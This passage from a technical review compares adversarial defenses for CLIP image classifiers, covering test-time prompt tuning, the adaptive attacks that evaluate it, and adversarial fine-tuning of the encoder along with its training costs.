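TAPT, R-TPT and SS-TPT each tune the prompt with a single step of Adam or a close variant. On the first step, these optimizers rescale each entry of the gradient so that only its sign remains. Apart from weight decay and entries with tiny gradients, R-TPT therefore moves every prompt value by 0.005, and the image affects only the direction. The exact derivative of such a step is close to zero, so an attacker who uses it will learn almost nothing about how to steer the tuning and needs a smooth substitute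 for the sign. This may not matter much for R-TPT, since tuning the prompt adds only a point or two of robust accuracy once the weighted vote is in place. The attacker could ignore the tuning and concentrate on the vote.

### Why evaluators distrust untested defenses

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses presented at one conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

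Later authors often included adaptive attacks, but many of these were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defenses whose designers had already attempted an adaptive evaluation. So an adaptive test by a defense's own designers is better than none, but hardly conclusive.

The closest precedent for test-time tuning is *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined defenses that optimize something for each input to an ordinary image classifier. None improved significantly on the underlying fixed model, and some made it both less robust and slower.

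If the same were true of R-TPT, its robust accuracy on a standard CLIP encoder would fall to nearly zero, which is the encoder's robust accuracy without a defense. On the TeCoA encoder above, it would fall from 23.9% to about 14%. This extrapolates from other models and methods, and R-TPT could be an exception, but it suggests that a test-time defense is safer on an encoder that is already robust.

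### The direct test of SS-TPT

Kim and Um attacked SS-TPT with a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy of the final, weighted prediction. The gradient runs through the whole procedure, with BPDA for the image transformations that have no useful derivative. The test covers Caltech101 and the textures of DTD. By the paper's default settings, it uses a ResNet50, 15 augmented views and ε = 1/255. These are robust accuracies:

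| Defense | Caltech101: fixed PGD | Caltech101: white-box attack | DTD: fixed PGD | DTD: white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-TPT | 81.0% | 69.3% | 34.6% | 22.1% |
| R-TPT | 69.3% | 66.2% | 27.1% | 18.9% |
| Plain averaging of views | 67.9% | 66.9% | 25.8% | 20.0% |
| Test-time counterattack (TTC) | 47.4% | 54.5% | 15.2% | 15.8% |

Under an adaptive attack, SS-TPT's robust accuracy falls by 11.7 points on Caltech101 and 12.5 on DTD. It keeps 86% and 64%, respectively, of the robust accuracy it had under the fixed attack. Undefended CLIP's robust accuracy under fixed PGD is 5.2% and 2.1%. Taken at face value, these results show that SS-TPT keeps most of its protection.

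Kim and Um describe the white-box attack only for SS-TPT, so the figures for the other defenses probably come from images crafted to attack SS-TPT. That would explain why TTC does better under the white-box attack than under fixed PGD. It would also mean that R-TPT's 66.2% and 18.9% are transfer results, which are weak evidence of how R-TPT would perform against an attacker who plans for it.

On DTD, the attack removes 36% of SS-TPT's robust accuracy and 30% of R-TPT's. A well-aimed attack on SS-TPT should harm it much more than R-TPT. The two methods are similar enough that some transfer is natural, but the small difference could also mean that the attack was not very strong. Kim and Um's fixed attack on this encoder takes only seven steps. If the white-box attack is equally short, a longer one with gradients averaged over many draws could do considerably more damage. The test also uses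 a small perturbation budget, and the paper reports no adaptive attack on SS-TPT at ε = 4/255.

### Related defenses under adaptive attack

The best-documented adaptive tests on CLIP cover defenses that do not tune prompts. They are still relevant to R-TPT and SS-TPT because most of those defenses, like these two, rely on altered copies of the image.

Su and Balogh's method, ATAC (augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction), works on a standard ViT-B/32 as follows:

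1. Make five copies of the image: a mirror image and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees in each direction.
2. Record how the embedding moves from the original image to each copy, and average the five movements.
3. Compute τ, the average cosine similarity between the individual movements and their mean. An attacked image tends to give a high τ, because the copies all weaken the same perturbation.
4. If τ exceeds 0.85, move the embedding seven times as far in the direction of the mean.

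(The published formulas have the opposite sign and would push the embedding away from the copies. Presumably this is a slip.)

Under a fixed PGD attack at ε = 4/255, ATAC averages 80.9% robust accuracy over 13 datasets, compared with 60.2% clean accuracy. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is suspicious, and Su and Balogh investigated. They attribute it to the attack leaking information about the true label. PGD uses that label to push the embedding away from the right class, and the copies reveal the direction of the push, so ATAC only has to reverse it.

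They tested this on six datasets with attacks that give the defense less information. Robust accuracy fell from 81.4% to 54.1% when PGD stopped at the first wrong prediction, and to 35.4% when it aimed at a chosen wrong class. Neither attack requires knowledge of ATAC. When they raised the perturbation budget to 127.5/255, robust accuracy rose to 88.7%. A sound attack with that budget reduces accuracy to the level of guessing, so the fixed attack was not searching for the images that defeat the defense.

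R-TPT seems to do better on this check. In Su and Balogh's tests with a 10-step fixed attack, its average robust accuracy falls from 50.7% to 33.1% as the budget grows from 1/255 to 4/255, whereas ATAC's rises from 60.0% to 80.9%. Accuracy would be expected to fall in a sound evaluation, but the fall doesn't show that the attack is strong.

#### Luring the correction or avoiding it

Su and Balogh designed two adaptive attacks on ATAC, both with ten steps of 1/255 and the smooth gate described above. The Lure attack switches the correction on and makes the corrected prediction wrong by maximizing the corrected embedding's loss plus τ. The Avoid attack is meant to keep the correction off by maximizing the uncorrected embedding's loss minus τ.

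They also ran two adaptive attacks on TTC, the counterattack defense by Xing and colleagues, and gave them the same names. TTC adds its own perturbation by a short optimization, which makes it a useful example of attacking an inner optimization. In the published pseudocode, one counterattack step stands in for the whole optimization, and the attack averages over 40 random draws to estimate whether TTC will act. These are robust accuracies at ε = 4/255:

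| Dataset | TTC: fixed PGD | TTC: Lure | TTC: Avoid | ATAC: fixed PGD | ATAC: Lure | ATAC: Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 86.3% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| Caltech256 | 27.3% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 90.9% | 15.8% | 47.5% |
| Pets | 24.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 87.5% | 10.8% | 45.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 4.2% | 18.3% |
| EuroSAT | 13.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 66.6% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
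| DTD | 11.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 76.1% | 3.3% | 15.4% |
| Average | 16.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% | 79.7% | 7.7% | 24.6% |

(The averages here come from the rows. The published ones differ from them by up to 3 points.)

Under the Lure attack, ATAC keeps about a tenth of its robust accuracy and TTC about a fifteenth. The accuracies under adaptive attack are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests 240 test images per dataset, so small differences mean little. Su and Balogh give TTC a counterattack budget of 2/255 here, half the budget in their main comparison, which may account for part of TTC's drop in accuracy.

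Su and Balogh call ATAC's remaining 7.7% robustness nontrivial. It is higher than TTC's, but it is an upper bound from a ten-step attack, and more steps or restarts could lower it. Su and Balogh suspect that the Lure attack works because it finds perturbations that the rotations and the mirror image weaken less. Someone attacking R-TPT or SS-TPT would look for perturbations with the same property.

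#### A stronger counterattack

In a separate paper, SS-TPT's authors tested another defense of their own. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, extend TTC to two views of the image and adjust the strength of the counterattack to how badly each view seems to be corrupted. They call the method MAC. On a ViT-B/32, averaged over ten datasets, the results are:

| Defense | Fixed PGD, 100 steps | Fixed AutoAttack | Attack designed for MAC |
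|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 45.2% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| R-TPT | 37.5% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| TTC | 6.8% | 8.4% | 2.4% |

MAC loses 61% of its robust accuracy to an attack that differentiates through MAC's procedure with BPDA. R-TPT loses almost none to the same attack, as expected, because the attack ignores R-TPT's views, tuning and vote. An attack adapted to one method may reveal little about another, so this comparison does not show that R-TPT withstands adaptive attacks better than MAC.

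### What the defenders reply

One reply is that attacking the full procedure takes longer. Su and Balogh measured 0.65 seconds per image for their attacks on ATAC, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 seconds for those on TTC, and count this as an advantage of ATAC. Attacks on R-TPT would take much longer, since R-TPT itself took 916 seconds to classify 1,000 images in their tests. If one attack step takes three times as long as one run of the defense, a 100-step attack on R-TPT would take just under 5 minutes per image, or about 46 minutes with each gradient averaged over ten draws.

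This could deter someone who wants to alter millions of images or has to alter a video feed as it arrives, but it would not stop someone who needs to get one picture past a filter. The attacker also needs extra computation only for the images worth attacking, while the defender needs it for every image.

Random views make an attack take more computation because the attacker needs extra draws, but they also have drawbacks for the defender. When Su and Balogh made ATAC's flips and rotations random, its robust accuracy under fixed PGD fell from 76.6% to 33.1% on five datasets, probably because the random changes were often too mild. Randomness also helps an attacker who can retry. If a defense classifies an attacked image correctly in 70% of its runs, an attacker who can submit the image five times has an 83% chance of at least one success. Random views therefore suit a service that sees each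 image once better than one that allows repeated attempts.

Sheng and colleagues justify their fixed attack with a stronger argument, that real attackers lack full access. This argument applies to attackers who prepare images to fool many unknown systems at once, or who made them before the defense existed, and results from the fixed attack are a reasonable guide to the threat they pose. It doesn't apply to an insider, or to anyone attacking a product known to use a published defense. The code for TAPT, R-TPT, SS-TPT and MAC is public, so an attacker who guesses the method can often guess the default settings too. An outsider can also attack without gradients by querying the finished system, as Square Attack does. At the speed Su and Balogh measured for R-TPT, 5,000 queries would take about 76 minutes, though a service could make this harder by limiting queries.

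An attacker can also plan for a defense without knowing exactly what it is. DI²-FGSM is a transfer attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, which makes the perturbation depend less on exact pixel positions. It is weaker than PGD against undefended CLIP in Wang and colleagues' tests, but Kim and Um found it far stronger against R-TPT on a ViT-B/32. Robust accuracy was 20.8%, compared with 37.5% under PGD, presumably at the same budget. The attack also reduced MAC's robust accuracy to 21.3%, not far above the result of the attack designed for MAC. In the SS-TPT paper's tests, at ε = 1/255 on a ResNet50, it lowered R-TPT's accuracy by less than 3 points on Caltech101 and less than 1 on DTD, so this weakness may appear mainly at larger budgets.

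## How does prompt tuning compare with adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder?

When both start from the same standard encoder and train on the same images, adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP more robust than visual prompts do. Prompts need far less storage, but training them takes nearly as much computation per image, because both methods have to run the attack through the image encoder. Fine-tuning also produces a more robust encoder that can protect other systems built on it, whereas a text prompt protects only the classifier that uses it.

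### What each fine-tuning method preserves

Adversarial fine-tuning can make CLIP robust on the training images while damaging what it learned about everything else. The main methods differ in which part of the original model they are designed to preserve.

TeCoA (2023) keeps the connection between images and texts by training the image encoder to match each attacked image to the text of its class. Ordinary adversarial training uses class labels with no text attached. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), this disconnects the image encoder's training from the text encoder, and their shared embedding space collapses.

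PMG-AFT, the method in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), is also designed to keep the original model's predictions. It adds a penalty to TeCoA's loss when the tuned model's class probabilities move away from the original CLIP's. CAPT later used a similar target to train prompts. FARE (2024) needs no class texts because it keeps the original image embeddings.

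AdvFLYP (April 2026) returns to the objective that CLIP was first trained with. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that classification is a poor substitute, partly because it matches every picture of a dog to the same short text. They collected one million image-text pairs from the web and train as follows:

1. Take a batch of N = 256 pairs.
2. Perturb all the images together, in two PGD steps at ε = 1/255, to increase the loss below.
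3. Update the image encoder to reduce the loss, and leave the text encoder frozen.

With s_ij for the cosine similarity between attacked image i and text j, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first term is low when each image matches its own text better than the other 255 texts, and the second is low when each text matches its own image best. The full version of AdvFLYP adds penalties for changes in the embeddings and in the predictions.

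### Prompts and fine-tuning in the same test

In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao and colleagues trained visual prompts and the encoder's weights with the same losses. Visual prompts worked better when the loss used no text, and fine-tuning worked better when it did. A likely reason is that fine-tuning can change the encoder much more than a prompt can, which helps when the loss uses text, but without text nothing stops those changes from breaking the match between images and texts.

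A later paper measured the difference in detail. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*, trained visual tokens and full encoders on ImageNet, then tested both on ImageNet and 14 other datasets. These are average accuracies for a ViT-B/32 trained with TeCoA's loss, with the same ε in training and testing:

| ε | Clean: visual prompt | Clean: fine-tuning | PGD: visual prompt | PGD: fine-tuning | AutoAttack: visual prompt | AutoAttack: fine-tuning |
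|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.0% | 52.6% | 32.3% | 38.9% | 30.3% | 37.6% |
| 2/255 | 42.6% | 49.1% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 25.3% |
| 3/255 | 33.9% | 42.9% | 12.3% | 19.6% | 8.9% | 17.9% |
| 4/255 | 26.8% | 37.7% | 11.0% | 14.8% | 7.2% | 13.0% |

At the smallest perturbation budget, undefended CLIP has 7.2% robust accuracy under PGD. The prompt achieves 79% of fine-tuning's gain over that baseline while training about 0.1% as many parameters. At 4/255, the prompt has little more than half of fine-tuning's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is 11 points lower.

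The choice of attack also matters more for the prompt than for the fine-tuned encoder. At 4/255, switching from PGD to AutoAttack removes 35% of the prompt's robust accuracy but only 12% of the encoder's. FAP's joint prompts also lost a lot of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so a comparison that uses only PGD probably overstates the robustness of prompts with visual tokens.

Dong and colleagues repeated the test with other losses, including that of their own method, AoS (alignment of subspaces). AoS represents an image by a group of altered copies and a class by a group of rephrased texts, and aligns the two groups. These are the results at ε = 1/255:

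| Loss | Clean: visual prompt | Clean: fine-tuning | AutoAttack: visual prompt | AutoAttack: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.0% | 52.6% | 30.3% | 37.6% |
| PMG-AFT | 52.6% | 57.4% | 30.8% | 38.1% |
| FARE | 52.8% | 59.7% | 30.6% | 37.2% |
| AoS | 54.4% | 61.7% | 32.1% | 42.2% |

Replacing TeCoA's loss with AoS's raises clean accuracy by 9.1 points for fine-tuning but only 3.4 for prompt tuning, and robust accuracy by 4.6 and 1.8 points respectively. The prompt seems to have too little influence on the encoder to benefit fully from a better loss.

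The prompts might do better with other training settings, because Dong and colleagues chose theirs with a short search on 1% of ImageNet and kept them for all other experiments. The prompt's size is also unclear. The supplement gives it as 100, but the reported parameter counts for ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 both match ten tokens in every layer. Prompting every layer is the stronger design, so the prompt's position probably doesn't explain its weaker results.

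The test also measures how well protection generalizes, because training used only one of the 15 datasets. It does not show how the two approaches compare when a defender has labeled images from the target dataset.

### An addition to fine-tuning or a substitute for it?

The APT, MoAPT and CAPT papers compare learned prompts with hand-written prompts on the same frozen TeCoA encoder. The gain over hand-written prompts measures what a learned prompt adds to adversarial fine-tuning, but not whether it could replace fine-tuning, because the TeCoA encoder has already been fine-tuned.

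Testing whether prompt tuning can replace adversarial fine-tuning requires a standard encoder, meaning one that has not been adversarially fine-tuned. On such an encoder at ε = 1/255, a text prompt alone adds little robustness, but FAP, which also trains visual tokens, is a viable alternative to TeCoA.

Fine-tuning performs better in Dong and colleagues' test, where the prompt also trains on ImageNet. FAP's small lead over TeCoA doesn't contradict this result, because FAP trained on images from each test dataset.

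The same difference in data complicates claims about what a prompt adds. A fairer baseline would train the TeCoA encoder further on the same images as the prompt. Li and colleagues partly tested this by training a linear layer, which was about as robust as APT with enough data. Some of APT's gain therefore comes from having labeled images of the right classes, whichever parameters the defender trains.

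### How robust are current fine-tuned encoders?

Xing and colleagues retrained the main methods with a ViT-B/32 and tested them with hand-written prompts on 14 datasets other than ImageNet. The attacks used ε = 1/255:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust: PGD, 10 steps | Robust: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defense | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.05% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
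| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| AdvFLYP, basic | 54.3% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP, full | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

Under AutoAttack, the full version of AdvFLYP has robust accuracy 5.5 points higher than TeCoA's, and its clean accuracy is 4.5 points higher. Its clean accuracy is still 6.2 points below CLIP's, while FARE's is only 2.6 points below.

These encoders offer little protection against perturbations larger than those they were trained on. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, accuracy falls to 20.4% for the full AdvFLYP and 16.6% for TeCoA. At 4/255, it falls to 4.0% and 2.5%, respectively.

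Fine-tuned encoders can also look robust only because the attack is weak. In the same experiments, TGA-ZSR, which guides the encoder towards the image regions that match the class text, had 37.9% robust accuracy under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. Gradient masking is a likely cause, though the result comes from a retrained model and could reflect a problem with that run.

#### FARE's figures disagree

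FARE's robust accuracy depends greatly on who trained it. Schlarmann and colleagues found it slightly less robust than TeCoA, with clean accuracy close to the original CLIP's. Dong and colleagues also measured a small gap under PGD, with 37.9% for FARE and 38.9% for TeCoA. In Chen and colleagues' tests of learned prompts, the FARE encoder was more robust than the TeCoA encoder of the same size. Xing and colleagues' FARE encoder is the outlier, with robust accuracy 12 points below TeCoA's.

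The choice of datasets can't explain this. On STL10, a dataset of everyday-object images that both groups used, FARE has 84.4% robust accuracy in Dong and colleagues' test and 59.8% in Xing and colleagues'. Xing and colleagues trained with two attack steps, while Schlarmann and colleagues recommend ten. Whatever the cause, the table above probably understates what FARE can do.

#### Is it the objective or the data?

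AdvFLYP changes both the loss and the training images, so Xing and colleagues tried the contrastive loss on ImageNet with ordinary class texts. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.2%, one point below TeCoA's. When they gave the ImageNet images detailed captions from a language model, robustness exceeded that of earlier methods but stayed below AdvFLYP's. The contrastive loss seems to need varied texts, and varied images help further.

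AdvFLYP, which trained on web data, has 31.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet under PGD, compared with 39.4% for PMG-AFT, which trained on ImageNet itself. But AdvFLYP leads by an average of one point on four variants of ImageNet in other styles or settings.

#### Tuning the text encoder as well

CLIP's original training updated both encoders, so a closer copy of it would tune the text encoder too. This made AdvFLYP worse:

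| Trained part | Clean accuracy | Robust: PGD | Robust: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |
| Image and text encoders | 53.8% | 35.7% | 33.9% |

Xing and colleagues suspect that training distorts the text encoder for no benefit, since the attack reaches only the image encoder. Similarly, APT's changes to the class texts make CLIP worse at recognizing new classes. But APT usually trains for one known dataset, where better-fitting texts can outweigh this loss.

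Tuning the text encoder makes sense when the attacker can change the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) fine-tunes this encoder against altered texts and reports better accuracy under such attacks and more robust text-to-image retrieval. The paper trains the text and image encoders separately and does not test an attack on both at once.

Dong and colleagues tested models with fine-tuned image encoders against an attack that altered both image and text. TeCoA's robust accuracy fell from 38.9% under PGD on the image alone to 25.1% under the combined attack, and AoS's fell from 43.9% to 29.5%.

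### What does training cost?

The number of trained parameters differs enormously:

| Trained part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Text prompt, 16 shared vectors | 8,192 |
| Visual tokens in Dong and colleagues' test, ViT-B/32 | about 92,000 |
| Text prompt, 16 separate vectors for each of 1,000 classes | about 8.2 million |
| Image encoder, ViT-B/32 | about 86 million |
| Image encoder, ViT-L/14 | about 307 million |

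At four bytes per number, a shared prompt takes 33 kilobytes and a ViT-B/32 image encoder takes 344 megabytes. Someone who needs a separate defense for each of many tasks can store thousands of prompts in the space of one encoder. Training a prompt also takes less memory. Each trained parameter needs a gradient, and an optimizer such as Adam stores two more numbers for it. Together, these take about one gigabyte for the encoder and about 100 kilobytes for a shared prompt.

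The saving in computation is much smaller. Take one forward pass of an image through the encoder as the unit. Sending gradients back to the encoder's inputs takes roughly another unit, and computing gradients for its weights takes roughly one more. A PGD step needs a forward pass and gradients at the pixels, or two units. With three attack steps, the work per image is approximately:

| Trained part | Attack | Training update | Total in the image encoder |
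|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the image encoder | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Visual tokens | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Text vectors | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Compared with fine-tuning the encoder, a visual prompt saves about 11% and a text prompt about 22%. With ten attack steps, the totals are 23 for fine-tuning, 22 for a visual prompt and 21 for a text prompt, so the savings shrink to about 4% and 9%.

Even this saving can disappear for a text prompt. Each update changes the texts of all the classes, so the text encoder has to process them again for every batch and pass gradients back to the prompt vectors. TeCoA encodes its class texts once and stores the results. Suppose encoding a text takes two thirds as much computation as encoding an image, roughly the ratio for ViT-B/32. With 100 classes and APT's batches of 32 images, the text encoder adds about 4 units per image, for a total of 11. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes,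 the total is about 49 units per image, over five times as much as fine-tuning the whole encoder, unless the defender uses larger batches.

#### The saving comes from using fewer images

*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* criticizes earlier methods for needing huge amounts of time and computation to train on all of ImageNet. This is a fair argument for few-shot training, but it concerns the amount of data, not the number of parameters.

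By a rough estimate from the settings described earlier, TeCoA takes about 59 million units of computation with Schlarmann and colleagues' recipe, which passes twice through 1.28 million images with ten attack steps. APT takes about 3.6 million, or a sixteenth as much, on a dataset of 100 classes with 16 images per class and 200 passes. Prompts for 16 such datasets would therefore take about as much computation as one TeCoA encoder, which works with any list of classes. APT also needs a TeCoA encoder to start with, so the defender must train or download one.

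A company or a university laboratory can manage the computation that adversarial fine-tuning requires, at least with a ViT-B/32. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) calls fine-tuning cost-effective, in contrast to adversarial training during CLIP's original training, which takes far more computation. Xing and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single A100 GPU. Dong and colleagues' more complicated method took 96 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight A100s. The argument for prompts is stronger for much larger encoders, and for defenders who can download a robust encoder and only need to adapt it.

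#### AdvPT's hundredfold saving

Zhang and colleagues claim that AdvPT reduces the compute needed for adversarial training about a hundredfold. A reduction of that size can come from attacking each image only once. AdvPT runs one ten-step attack on each image and encodes the result, which takes 21 units of compute, then reuses the stored embedding for 100 training passes. Repeating the attack and encoding in every pass would take 2,100 units.

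The saving factor equals the number of passes, so it depends on what AdvPT is compared with. On ImageNet, AdvPT makes only five passes, which would make the saving fivefold. TeCoA with Schlarmann and colleagues' settings makes two passes and needs 46 units per image, about twice as many as AdvPT. These figures exclude the text encoder, which AdvPT still has to run throughout training.

Caching the attacked images would save as much for any method that trains only on the text side, or for a linear layer on top of the encoder. Caching doesn't work for visual prompts or fine-tuning, because both change the image embeddings during training. It also reduces robustness, since AdvPT did much worse than APT in Zhao and colleagues' test against an attacker who knew the prompt.

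### Which other systems benefit?

CLIP's image encoder has many uses besides classification. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, most large vision-language models rely on it. LLaVA, for example, passes the encoder's output to a language model without using any class texts, so a learned text prompt does not help it.

The same is true of a search engine that finds similar pictures by comparing image embeddings. If users search with text, the operator could place learned vectors in front of each query, but those vectors were fitted to a list of class names, not free text. The stored image embeddings would be as easy to manipulate as before.

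Adversarial fine-tuning changes the encoder itself. In their earlier paper on test-time counterattack, Xing and colleagues added random noise to clean images and found that fine-tuning makes the encoder much less sensitive to small pixel changes. Any system that uses the encoder can benefit from this reduced sensitivity.

A language model trained on the original CLIP's embeddings needs embeddings of the same kind, but fine-tuning the encoder with TeCoA can change them substantially. Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE with large vision-language models in mind. It keeps the embeddings close to the original ones, so such a model can use the robust encoder without retraining. For this purpose, FARE's similarity to CLIP may matter more than its slightly lower robustness in classification.

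Visual prompts fall between these two cases. They change the image embeddings, so LLaVA could in principle add robust visual tokens to its encoder. But if the tokens were trained for classification, they may have moved the embeddings away from those the language model was trained on, as TeCoA does. LLaVA also wouldn't use the text half of a joint prompt.

Fine-tuning gives only partial protection in these systems as well. Dong and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned BLIP, a model that matches images with texts and writes captions. After fine-tuning with TeCoA's approach, an attack at ε = 1/255 reduced BLIP's caption score (CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions) from 96.9 to 57.8. With AoS, the score fell from 101.5 to 62.1. In one example, the TeCoA version described an attacked picture of a butterfly as a sailboat at sea. They trained BLIP directly, so the experiment does not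 measure what BLIP would gain from a robust encoder taken from CLIP.

Systems that share a fine-tuned encoder also share its disadvantages. In Xing and colleagues' tests, TeCoA lowered clean accuracy on Food101 from 83.8% to 55.8%, and every system that switched to that encoder would recognize food less accurately. A text prompt doesn't change the encoder, so a company can use it for one classifier, remove it at any time and keep the original CLIP for everything else.
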